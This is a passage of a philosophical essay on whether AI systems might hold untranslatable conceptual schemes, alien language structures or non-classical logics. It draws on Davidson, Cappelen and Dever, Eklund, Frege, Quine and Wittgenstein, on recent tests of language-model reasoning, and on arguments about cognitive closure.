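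In Davidson's version, the interpreter starts by knowing only which sentences the speakers accept as true, and when. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose two friends watch a ketch sail by and one of them calls it a yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place on each.) The speaker may have mistaken the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from his friend. His friend works out what he means by assuming that he is probably right about what is in front of him.

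An interpreter who knows nothing of a language has to do this on a large scale. If people accept a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sensible first guess is that it means "It is raining." An interpreter who took it to mean "The sun is shining" would have to believe that the speakers got the weather wrong every time. The first guess follows the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent to interpret them at all. (How much this limits the logic a speaker could follow is a separate question.) Davidson insisted that charity is not optional, because until an interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with sentences of their own, nothing counts as what the speaker believes, and so there are no mistakes to find.

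This is awkward for anyone who thinks that part of a language might express a different scheme. Suppose its speakers reject a sentence that seems to translate something we all accept. We can say that they hold a different opinion, or that they have a different concept and our translation is wrong. According to Davidson, no evidence could force the choice. Evans-Pritchard's informant, for example, would not accept that extra *benge* would kill a bird that the oracle ought to spare. He may have had a false belief about a poison, or he may have had no concept of poison and meant something else by *benge*.

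Davidson therefore concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own. He also rejected the claim that everybody shares one scheme, because that claim makes sense only if it makes sense to say that schemes differ.

### How much of this survives?

Davidson's first step, from schemes to languages, is open to doubt. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only one notion of a scheme, which he took from Quine, and that other notions survive. In a 1981 reply that Wang quotes, Quine was content to give up talk of very alien schemes and speak instead of a language "awkward or baffling to translate", which makes the difference one of degree.

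Belief frameworks can differ within a single language. Davidson's argument challenges the idea of a framework that nobody could put into English even with unlimited patience, but it doesn't count against a machine whose basic assumptions people understand and reject. His account of charity helps explain why such a machine is intelligible. QT-1 spoke perfect English and agreed with the engineers about the dials, the beams, the telescope and the books in the library, so the engineers could tell exactly which of its beliefs they thought absurd. The Azande likewise agreed with their visitor about termites and fowls.

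The most common complaint about Davidson's argument is that he confused what exists with what people could recognise. Ants walking over a printed page can't recognise that it contains language, even though it does. Perhaps there is something that people are similarly unable to recognise. Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson along these lines. Wang divides Davidson's case into two arguments, one of which depends on whether anyone could verify that an alternative scheme exists.

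Davidson could answer that the example is easy to understand only because people can read the page. He was asking what it would mean to call something a language if no one who uses the word "language" could interpret any of it. That is a fair question, but it is hard to see why something must be interpretable by humans to exist. His argument seems much stronger as a claim about evidence. If people could not interpret any of a machine's output, they would have no good reason to think that it expressed beliefs.

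Even that may be too strong, because people can have evidence of a language without a translation. Archaeologists are confident that Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, records a language, although nobody can read it. They base this on how the signs recur, the layout of the tablets and the numerals. No one thinks Linear A is impossible to translate, only that too little of it survives.

Davidson considered a case in which the evidence comes from a go-between. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English because small differences at each step have added up. Davidson replied that people would have to ask how they knew the Saturnians were translating at all. If the Saturnians told them so, people would begin to wonder whether they had translated Saturnian correctly.

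This reply seems too quick. If a translation of Saturnian had worked for years in trade, engineering and gossip, one surprising report would be a poor reason to throw it out. People could also look for effects of Plutonian speech. If a Saturnian listened to a Plutonian for an hour and could then repair a machine it had been unable to fix that morning, it would presumably have learned something by listening. Davidson might say that people had now translated a little Plutonian, since they knew the talk was about the machine, but a person can know what a lecture is about without being able to translate it.

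Wang agrees with critics who find the principle of charity untenable. Rejecting it may not defeat Davidson's argument, though. *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989), which defends the argument, holds that its force does not come from charity. The claim about partial failure also proves less than it first appears to. Perhaps nothing settles whether Newton had a different concept of mass or different beliefs about mass, but a student moving from one theory to the other has the same amount to learn either way.

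### A cause without a name

Cappelen and Dever think AI systems could have alien contents, and offer two imaginary examples. In one, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system the community's medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity, traffic data and much else. It finds a pattern that accounts for the deaths and identifies some things that carry it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The cause might be a known disease, or a new one that has no name yet. But it might also fit no existing category, such as disease or violence, and people would then struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

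Their other example is a mapmaking system that may redesign its own methods. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to people. It represents distances in a geometry that does not match ordinary space, combines spatial, temporal and political relations in a single arrangement, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols on the map. Eventually, people may be unable to recognise the result as a map.

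The data-mining system does not really contradict Davidson. He accepted that a language may contain a word with no equivalent in another language, as long as enough of the surrounding language can be translated to show where the gap is. Here people know that the missing word describes something, that it applies to these patients and those birds, and that it has to do with early death. Cappelen and Dever similarly say that the system's new category is at least a category, and that people might learn it from examples.

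People lose that help with the map-maker. A map need not contain anything like a noun, a verb or a sentence, so a translator would not know what to look for. People would still know that they had built the system to map a certain region, and they could watch whether a vehicle steered by the maps reached its destination. Success would be good evidence that the maps represented something about the region, but, as with QT-1's steady beam, people could not work out from success alone what that something was.

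Cappelen and Dever expect followers of Quine and Davidson to object that radical translation will always produce some result. Cappelen and Dever doubt this for two reasons. First, an interpreter might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently but find no human category that sorted them the same way. Second, depending on the version, the method requires a speaker who has beliefs and desires, acts rationally, or has knowledge, and an AI system may meet none of these conditions.

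The reason about sorting is the better one here, because on that view intelligent behaviour counts as evidence of thought even before any translation. Davidson doubted that people could attribute finely distinguished beliefs to a creature whose speech they did not understand. But if a system sorts ten thousand new cases consistently, and its sorting predicts who will fall ill, it is reasonable to think the system tracks something, even if people describe it badly.

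The other reason can't show that a machine might have an untranslatable belief framework, since a system without beliefs has no belief framework. Whether the reason applies also depends on the machine. Cappelen and Dever discuss GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that did little except continue text. A system that attempts a task, meets obstacles and tries something else gives an interpreter much more behavior to explain, and that is all an interpreter needs to attribute beliefs in the functional sense.

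If translation is no longer the test, people need another way to tell alien meaning from noise. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When told that a rock has no intentions and takes part in no conventions, he replies that those are how humans mean things, and that rocks do it through the position of their quartz crystals. To rule out his claim, Cappelen and Dever ask what meanings are for. A system built to guide the world economy might produce outputs that correspond to probabilities over strategies in simulated games. If those probabilities help explain how the system spots opportunities and why its guidance succeeds or fails, there is a reason to treat them as what the outputs mean. There is no such reason with the rock, because interpreting its crystals explains nothing about it.

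### Bridges and "gloobish"

If a machine does use contents that people lack, Cappelen and Dever propose two responses, which they call bridging and integration.

Bridging means finding something in human terms that corresponds to the machine's content without being the same. Similar content can be enough, as it is between people who associate slightly different things with a name. In other cases, one content may be part of the other. For example, a verbal description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting represents, but a listener still learns something true about it.

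More interesting bridges connect contents of different types. Some philosophers, called expressivists, think that a moral statement expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. A philosopher who thinks that all statements describe facts can't translate what an expressivist means by "murder is wrong", but can replace it with a report that the speaker is against murder. Replacing "ouch" with "I am in pain" is similar. The report says something that "ouch" does not, but anyone who always made this kind of replacement would follow most of the conversation. To build such a bridge to a machine, people would have to know what function its contents serve, and Cappelen and Dever concede that existing accounts of that function are modelled on human beings.

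Integration means learning the content itself instead of looking for a substitute. The obvious way is to introduce a new word and defer to the machine about its meaning, but Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring, using the invented word "gloobish". In semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", so the machine is part of the definition. In metasemantic deference, the machine only determines what the word stands for. If the red light tracks some property, "gloobish" means that property, and the definition doesn't mention the light or the machine.

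Anyone can achieve semantic deference by announcing it, so it has little value. A person could decide that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek without learning any Greek. But deference still has some use, since doctors who knew only that the red light had flashed for certain patients could count how many of them died early.

Metasemantic deference would make the machine's concept a part of English. People already defer to each other in this way. A customer who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still order an elm from a nursery, because the word gets its meaning partly from people who can tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever are not sure that people can defer to machines in the same way. Deferring to somebody may involve respecting their knowledge, and it is unclear whether an AI system has knowledge in the relevant sense. It is also not obvious that a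 human practice of deference could establish a link to a language that works differently.

These doubts are specifically about deference. People might also learn the content by working alongside the machine or by studying many examples. Researchers have begun to try this by giving new words to concepts taken from real models. Experiments, rather than philosophy, will have to settle whether it works in a given case.

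### Does a language model have a world of its own?

People apparently understand the output of language models easily. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, nevertheless defends the view that a language model constructs a "world within". The model has no contact with the things that words refer to. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers on the coast. It has an enormous web of relations between words and pieces of words, and Fazi thinks this web is coherent enough to count as a world, though not the one people live in.

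She first argued for this in 2024, and Denson used Davidson's argument against hers in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. When a model cites a book that does not exist, readers call this a hallucination. They can do this only because they take the model to be talking about real authors and real libraries, and to be right about most of them. If its world were separate from ours, nobody could identify its mistakes. Denson also points out that the model learned from text by people who were writing about the shared world, so its own text is indirectly connected to that world. The calculations inside the network are no more a language than the electrical activity in a brain is, so in Denson's view, people's failure to translate them is not evidence of a foreign conceptual scheme.

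Fazi replies that the mistake exists only for the human reader, since the model has produced a likely continuation, as it always does. In her view, people and machines exchange text but not necessarily its meaning. She describes a human world, a machine world and a shared world that has to be built between them. She compares the situation to a visit from extraterrestrials, who would still come from their own planet even if we communicated well with them.

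She also thinks Davidson misrepresented his opponents. Kuhn later described incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms rather than whole languages. Davidson also treated interpreting a language as though it were the same as translating it, whereas Feyerabend thought people could overcome failures of translation through practice and immersion.

Fazi seems right about immersion. Evans-Pritchard understood what the Azande said about the oracle, but he could not express his own doubts in their language. Someone can understand a language without being able to translate everything into or out of it.

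Fazi's account of mistakes is less convincing, at least for a model that can do more than produce text. Suppose the travel assistant believes a railway line is closed, then looks up the timetable, finds trains running and starts to offer them again. The best explanation is that its earlier belief was about the actual line and was wrong. Treating the belief as one about an inner world explains nothing more and makes it hard to see why the timetable would change it. Fazi's view is easier to defend for a model that only continues text and never learns the result. But Denson's point about second-hand connection still applies to such a model, and readers can still check much of what it writes.

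### When would a language really be alien?

Cappelen and Dever warn that ordinary English from a machine might not mean what it appears to mean. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund responds by first asking which differences should count as alien. He doesn't think the data-mining system's new category is alien. It resembles "grue", an adjective invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. A machine might have adjectives too peculiar for people to learn in practice, but they would still be adjectives, which human languages also have.

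Eklund calls a language "alien" only if it differs from ours in structure. Its sentences might be built from parts that neither name things nor describe them. More radically, the language might describe the world without having sentences that are true in some circumstances and false in others.

A language's strange appearance is weak evidence that it can't be translated. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a language without nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" is roughly "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund remarks, in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, that this language still uses verbs, which are familiar to every reader. People could also agree that putting two names side by side means that they name the same person. "Socrates Plato" would then mean that Socrates is Plato, which is false but easy to understand.

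Conversely, a model's sentences might look familiar but have an unfamiliar structure. Language models learn with general-purpose methods, whereas some linguists believe that people are born with mental machinery specifically for language. If those linguists are right, people and models might produce the same sentence so differently that it has a different structure in each case. Eklund calls this speculation and sees serious problems with it, since a general-purpose learner could acquire English's structure. He finds it more plausible that a language AI systems developed for themselves would have a different structure.

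Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, and wrote a book about them, *Alien Structure* (2024). He believes this because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing, though he thinks that every proposed example may be open to doubt. This keeps the possibility open, but it gives no reason to expect any particular machine to use an alien language.

### Thinking about what one cannot think

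McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that people can form the idea of an alien scheme. He argues that to think about somebody's concept of red, a person must know what it is a concept of, and so must have the concept of red too. If people can think about the concepts in a foreign scheme, they already have those concepts and the scheme is not alien. If they can't, they can only point at a creature that has the scheme and say "that scheme", without knowing what they are talking about. McGinn allows that such schemes may exist, but denies that people understand what they are saying when they suppose so.

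He overlooks the partial understanding that lies between having a concept and merely pointing to it. A person blind from birth can know that red is a colour, that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is closer to orange than to green, and that drivers stop when they see it. This is less than the concept sighted people have, but far more than a bare "that". Researchers who could locate an alien concept in a network but not say what it represents would be in a similar position.

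Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, a paper in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, tries to say what such people would have and lack. He starts from Eklund's book, which distinguishes presenting a feature of reality from merely describing it. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" report the same fact, but the second makes a number look like one of the things involved. A sentence that presents a fact also gets the fact's structure right. On Eklund's view, people could describe what an alien language is about but could not present it in their own languages.

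Richardson tests this by imagining angels who use the word "flurg". A human listener decides that a new English word, "F", will refer to whatever the angels mean by "flurg". Eklund grants that "F" might refer to the right thing but says it would not represent that thing in the way the angels do. Richardson thinks people could fix this with a further stipulation, because nothing in a symbol itself determines what structure it shows. Even the letter A could stand for "Socrates is wise" if its crossbar stood for Socrates, its two slanting strokes stood for being wise, and joining them meant that Socrates has that property.

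The match must preserve structure. A mapping *h* from one language to another must satisfy *h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*), where ∗ and ∘ are the ways the two languages combine their parts. Combining two parts and then mapping the result must give the same result as mapping the parts and then combining them. Richardson argues that people could in principle stipulate that "F" matches "flurg" in this way.

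He admits this may be hard or impossible in practice and claims only that nothing rules it out. Even so, the stipulation looks much like "iliadic", because saying that a word has the same structure as an angel's word, whatever that structure is, doesn't give anyone the structure.

Richardson partly accepts this, and distinguishes alien from familiar languages by the minds needed to understand them rather than by their words. A listener understands a sentence directly if hearing it brings the thought itself to mind, and indirectly by knowing that the sentence has a certain meaning. On his account, an alien language is one that nobody could understand directly without mental resources that human languages do not require. People might lack those resources and still understand the language indirectly.

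Somebody deaf from birth could learn to read a musical score, name every chord and say which one should come next without ever hearing music. A person who understood a machine's language only in that way might accurately report its conclusions and even the reasons it gave. But they would find it much harder to judge whether those reasons were good, because they could follow the rules connecting the statements but could not think the thoughts the statements express.

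## Could a machine follow different laws of logic?

A person who could not think a machine's thoughts might still follow the rules that connect its statements, but that would not help if people rejected those rules. Suppose a machine agreed that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale, but concluded that Moby Dick is not a mammal, and reasoned this way in every similar case. Most people would call the machine broken. The German logician Gottlob Frege asked what it would mean to call such a reasoner merely different.

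### A new kind of madness

Frege's thought experiment comes from the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (2013), whose first volume he published in German in 1893. Many logicians of the time, such as Benno Erdmann, treated the laws of logic as facts about how human minds work. Frege objected that being true is different from being taken to be true. The law of identity is that every object is identical with itself, whereas a claim that people in 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself would be about those people and could stop being true.

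If logic only described how humans think, we might one day find beings who think by other laws. Frege imagined beings whose laws flatly contradicted ours and led them to contrary results in practice. Someone who held this view of logic could only note that their laws differ from ours. Frege would call their thinking "a hitherto unknown type of madness", because he thought one still has to ask which side is right.

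Cerbone, in *How to Do Things with Wood*, finds two conflicting views of logic in Frege's foreword. Sometimes Frege treats the laws of logic as rules that thinkers ought to follow, much like moral rules. Thinkers can break such rules, and Frege says we can suppose that some beings reject the law of identity, but not that they are right. Elsewhere he treats logic as the background that makes agreement and disagreement possible. On that view, beings who rejected logic would not be making judgements at all, so they would not be reasoning badly.

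Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, draws a dilemma from this for anyone who claims that the aliens think by laws contrary to ours. If their judgements contradict ours, the two cannot both be true, so the claim already relies on a logical notion of contradiction that covers both sides. Without that notion, we could report only that the aliens make different noises from ours, and nothing in the noises would show that they were thinking. Conant compares this to the moos of two cows, which differ without disagreeing.

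The dilemma is a convincing argument that no mind could share no logic at all with people, but it does not rule out a mind that shares most of human logic and rejects the rest.

### Can people even ask the question?

Conant does not conclude that logical aliens are impossible, because a person has to understand a claim to affirm or deny it. If nobody can make sense of "illogical thought", then "illogical thought is impossible" makes no sense either.

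He contrasts this with Descartes's view that God could have made two contradictory statements both true, although human minds cannot conceive of it. Descartes said that people can know this without grasping it, just as they can touch a mountain but not put their arms around it. Conant thinks Descartes's claim only seems to describe something beyond human understanding.

Eight philosophers responded to Conant in *The Logical Alien* (2020), and he answered them at length. Several of the responses are about how to read earlier philosophers. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, disputes Conant's account of Frege, and A. W. Moore doubts that Descartes' considered view was the one Conant attributes to him. Barry Stroud also questions Conant's reading of Frege and doubts that philosophers can explain necessary truths.

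In his review of the book, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, Spinelli raises an objection that matters more for machines. He takes it from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who distinguished meaningless strings of words, such as "but or home", from phrases such as "round square", which mean something that cannot exist. People understand "round square" well enough to explain why there aren't any.

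Spinelli seems to be right about this. Mathematicians routinely suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there is none. They could not do so if the supposition were gibberish. We can also describe a mind that breaks the laws of logic without breaking them ourselves, just as we can describe a chess player who moves rooks diagonally, though it is harder to say whether that player is still playing chess.

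### Wood by the square metre

Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what the new madness would be like. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he imagined people who pile timber in heaps of different heights and charge by the area of ground each heap covers. They explain that anyone who buys more timber must pay more. A visitor tries to correct them by spreading out the logs from a tall, narrow heap. This might convince them, but they might also say that it is now a lot of wood, so it costs more. Wittgenstein thought we would then conclude that they mean something different by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment.

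Cerbone retells the story with an invented word. When the visitor spreads out the logs, the sellers say that the heap is now "plonk wood". If they also say "plonk silver" when handing over a larger number of coins, "plonk" may mean something like "valuable", and they may prize wide heaps for their beauty or for religious reasons. Once "plonk" replaces the English word "more", readers are much less tempted to say that the sellers have miscalculated.

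Stroud understood the scene differently, according to Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*. Stroud thought Wittgenstein was avoiding both Frege's view that such people would be insane and the opposite view, that people might simply count and infer in other ways. The sellers make sense at first, but they become harder to understand as we fill in the rest of their lives.

Wittgenstein says too little to settle what the sellers are doing, but further facts could. If they were surprised every winter when a wide, low heap burned out early, they would be making a mistake about quantity. If they knew exactly how long each heap would burn and still charged by area, they would have a different practice, no stranger than renting out flats by floor area regardless of ceiling height. A clever trader could buy tall heaps, spread them out and sell them at a profit, and whether the sellers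 felt cheated would help show which they were doing.

To show that they had another logic, the sellers would have to do something odder, such as count forty logs, agree that nobody had added any and that moving logs does not change their number, and then insist that there were now more than forty. But a visitor would then wonder whether the sellers' word for "more" meant "more".

### Contradictions and bad translators

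Quine (1960), in *Carnap and logical truth*, turned this kind of doubt into a general argument. Some anthropologists of the time suggested that certain peoples had a "pre-logical" mentality. Quine imagined such people accepting a sentence of the form "q ka bu q", which a translator renders as "p and not p". Whatever evidence the translator had that "ka" means "and" and "bu" means "not", the speakers' acceptance of the sentence is overwhelming evidence against that translation. Quine concluded that "pre-logicality is a trait injected by bad translators". Davidson later applied similar reasoning to beliefs in general.

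Cerbone also discusses Quine's example of someone who applies all the laws of "or" to the word "and", and vice versa. On a day with rain but no snow, this person says that "it is raining and it is snowing" is true. Quine thought it absurd to suppose that he means what we mean by "and" but has a strange theory about it. He has swapped the two words, so a translator can render his "and" as "or" and his "or" as "and".

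The argument is strong when speakers regularly accept a short, plain contradiction, but weaker when the contradiction is spread across many beliefs. The Azande's beliefs about inherited witchcraft implied both that everybody was a witch and that nobody was, but this does not show that Evans-Pritchard mistranslated them. People often fail to put their beliefs together, and a good translation has to allow for that.

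Quine's argument also has to allow for mistakes. If a travel assistant uses "not" correctly in ten thousand sentences and then writes that a train is running and is not running, the best explanation is that it has made a mistake. The argument would favour a new translation only if such sentences followed a pattern.

### Logics that people have already built

Some differences in logic remain even after words are swapped back. In classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, every statement is either true or false, and "A or not A" always holds. Intuitionistic logic grew out of the view that mathematicians should assert only what they can prove. An intuitionist will not assert "A or not A" without a way to establish either A or not A, and will not infer A merely from "not not A".

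For example, mathematicians might ask whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational. Let *x* be √2 raised to the power √2. If *x* is rational, it is an example. If *x* is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, which is √2 squared, or 2, so this is an example instead. A classical mathematician is satisfied, because one of the two cases must hold. An intuitionist objects that the proof assumes that *x* is either rational or irrational without showing which, and so never produces an example. (Other proofs do produce one, so intuitionists accept the theorem.)

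Paraconsistent logics reject the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a hospital file records both that Ann is allergic to penicillin and that she isn't. From "Ann is allergic" it follows that Ann is allergic or the Moon is made of cheese. Since the file also records that Ann is not allergic, it follows in classical logic that the Moon is made of cheese.

Paraconsistent logicians reject this argument. In one of their systems, a statement can be both true and false. If "Ann is allergic" is both, then "Ann is allergic or the Moon is made of cheese" is true, and so is "Ann is not allergic", but "the Moon is made of cheese" is only false. The last step of the argument is therefore invalid, because it leads from true statements to a false one. Some people who use these logics believe that there are true contradictions, while others only want a sensible way to reason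 from records that contradict each other.

Students learn both logics, so neither is beyond human capacity. Spinelli points out that classical and intuitionistic logicians do not seriously accuse each other of failing to think logically. They can also move between the two systems. A statement built only from words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if" is provable classically exactly when its double negation is provable intuitionistically. A machine that reasoned in either way would differ from most people, but they could learn its logic from a textbook. AI systems that write proofs for a proof checker such as Lean work in a logic that people designed.

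A follower of Quine could say that an intuitionist means something different by "not" than a classical logician does, so the two are not really disagreeing. Even if that is correct, someone who wants to understand the machine still has to learn its rules.

A logic that nobody has thought of yet is harder to discuss. In *Rethinking Mathematical Necessity*, Putnam compares the claim that people might revise the laws of logic to a riddle. A king orders a lady to come to a ball neither naked nor dressed, and she arrives wearing a fishnet. Until people hear the solution, they cannot say what obeying the order would mean. Putnam thinks "logic can be revised" has no clear sense until somebody produces an alternative. "This machine has its own logic" also has no clear sense if nobody can describe that logic. But the lady found a way to obey, so people's failure to think of an alternative does not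 show that there is none.

### What the Tortoise would not grant

If a machine did reject a basic rule, people might hope to argue it out of its position. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue of 1895, shows why this could fail. The Tortoise accepts two statements from an argument in geometry:

A. If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.

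Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says it does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this as a further premise, C, and it does. But it still does not accept Z, because it has not granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that as D, and the same thing happens again. Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps.

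Carroll's dialogue is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, but nobody published a reply to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The dialogue is commonly taken to show that a rule of inference is something a reasoner does, and that adding a description of the rule to the premises does not make anyone follow it. Frege had taken a similar view. As Conant notes, he wrote out his rules of inference in ordinary prose and did not try to express them in his logical notation.

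Telling a language model how to reason also adds text to its input. Unlike the Tortoise, models often act on such text, but not always fully. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 short arguments. One kind went like this: 2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, but people generally reject it in everyday reasoning. The four models trained to reason at length almost always accepted such arguments. When the researchers told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense, every model's answers moved closer to everyday judgements, but two models' answers still matched formal logic about as often as common sense.

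The instructions had an effect, so the models were not caught in Carroll's regress. But describing a way of reasoning was not enough to make them use it reliably. Post-training can change what a model does without persuading it of anything. The models' unusual answers came straight from human textbooks, so they were not signs of an alien logic.

### Another logic or a mistake?

One sign that a system follows a logic is that it treats arguments of the same form alike, whatever they are about. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Syllogistic Probe*, using an old disagreement among logicians. Traditional logicians assumed that the things under discussion exist, so in traditional logic "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that some unicorns are hairy animals. In modern logic it does not, because the first statement can be true even if there are no unicorns. Of 24 forms of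 argument valid in traditional logic, modern logicians accept only 15 without an extra premise.

The researchers built 9,600 arguments from these forms, in Chinese and English, about things that exist and things that don't. GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, accepted the 15 forms and rejected the other nine every time. This consistency is good evidence that it was applying modern logic. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, accepted about 99 per cent of the English arguments, as a traditional logician would.

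But a system that accepted every argument would have done the same, because every argument in the test was valid in traditional logic. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted nearly all of them and scored perfectly for consistency in three of the four conditions. The test would have to include arguments that both logics reject to distinguish a system that follows traditional logic from one that accepts everything.

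Even when a model's answers vary in a regular way, they can be hard to interpret. In English, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed modern logic almost perfectly when the arguments were about existing things and traditional logic when they were about nonexistent ones. One would expect the reverse, because traditional logic allows the inference from "all unicorns are hairy" to "some unicorns are hairy," which is riskier if there are no unicorns. The pattern might come from a rule that nobody has identified, or just from the way the model responds to unusual subjects.

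Models can also make systematic errors. "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" make it reasonable to expect that Tweety flies, but they do not prove it, because Tweety may be a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models systematically confused such reasonable expectations with strict deductions. The paper suggests that the models may read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". If so, Quine's advice applies, because the models interpret the sentence differently from people while following the same logic.

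A better test is whether a machine's unusual inferences are consistent with each other. If it rejects "A or not A" on intuitionistic grounds, it must also refuse to infer A from "not not A", because anyone who allows that step everywhere can prove "A or not A". A machine that rejects the principle but relies on the step has made a mistake. Likewise, a machine that tolerates contradictions must avoid the step that led from Ann's allergy to a cheese Moon. Testers should check for this consistency in long pieces of ordinary work, where the machine has to use its rules, as well as in its answers to questions about logic.

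If a machine's inferences fit no known logic, researchers could try to write down rules that predict its next thousand answers. Rules that succeeded would give them a new logic that other people could study. If they found none, they would normally have no reason to think the machine was following an alien logic rather than making mistakes. The exception would be a machine whose arguments looked full of gaps but whose conclusions kept turning out to be true whenever people could test them independently.

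## Are there truths that human minds cannot grasp?

If a machine reaches true conclusions through arguments that seem full of gaps, the arguments may be complete, and readers may lack the concepts to follow them. Philosophers debated whether human minds have such limits long before anyone built such machines, and much of the recent debate began with a puzzle about consciousness.

### Cognitive closure

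McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, gave the standard definition. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. It is closed to a theory if those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of the theory. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so a monkey may grasp properties that are closed to a rat, and a person may grasp properties that are closed to both. A property can also exist even if a type of mind is closed to it. Monkeys, for example, are made of electrons but presumably can't form the concept of an electron.

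Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that a truth counts as beyond the grasp of human minds only if the obstacle lies in the mind itself. Observing what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe and predicting a truly random event with certainty don't qualify, because nobody could do either, however clever they were.

McGinn illustrates closure with a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with all its ideas copied from things it has perceived. Such a mind could not form the idea of an atom, so it might wonder why water boils but would never understand why. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but people cannot form a concept of that property. He admits that the long history of failure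 to explain consciousness is only suggestive evidence for this.

He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude them. How parents pass on traits to their children seemed baffling before biologists worked out the structure of DNA, but it was still a problem in this sense. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) adds that a mystery for one species may be easy for another, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

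The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every mind is bounded. As Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Fodor reasoned that a mind must have some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, neither learn nor believe. He could not see how a mind could have such a structure without some beliefs being ruled out. The argument does not rely on evolution, so it applies to artificial minds as well as human ones.

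### The rat in the maze

Chomsky thinks human limits are obvious to anyone who accepts modern biology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rat can never learn a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers.
2. Human brains, like rats' brains, are organs that evolved.
3. So there are thoughts that human brains cannot form.
4. So some truths lie outside human reach.

The blog post *Cognitive Capacity* describes a prime-number maze in which a rat must turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh, eleventh and thirteenth branches, and so on up to perhaps the ninety-seventh. Chomsky says that rats fail however much training they get, because they lack the concept. The claim is plausible, but he cites no experiment. A proper test would be hard to design, because a rat could memorise the first few turns without any idea of primes, or fail later just because it had lost count. Many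 people would probably fail too if nobody told them the rule, but they could understand it once told.

It is also unclear how much evolution limits what people can understand. People understand prime numbers, even though our ancestors did not need them to have children. This weakens the pessimists' argument that human understanding is limited because natural selection is economical and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe.

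The argument that evolved brains cannot think some thoughts is better supported. Chomsky supports it by comparing the mind to the body. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and a creature whose genes set no limits would be a shapeless blob.

Vlerick accepts that there are limits on how people can think, but denies that some truths must therefore be out of reach. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates, and the other divides space into frames, divides each frame into smaller frames, and so on. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, yet both can find any point as precisely as they like. So a mind that cannot represent things in a particular way may still have access to them.

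This shows that Chomsky's conclusion does not follow, though it may still be true. The creature with the frames misses nothing because it can always make the frames smaller, but one that could only tell left from right would miss almost everything. The dispute is about which creature people resemble. Vlerick claims only that limits on human thought do not guarantee that some truths are beyond human understanding.

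### People who stay nine years old

Thomas Nagel made the case with people instead of rats in the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs his argument. People whose understanding never developed past that of a nine-year-old would never grasp some truths that other adults understand, including much of mathematics. Beings as far above us as we are above those people might likewise understand things that we never could.

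The argument doesn't require the superior beings to exist. If everyone except the permanent nine-year-olds died, the mathematics they could not follow would still be true. If one of them guessed that there were truths none of them could ever understand, the guess would be correct.

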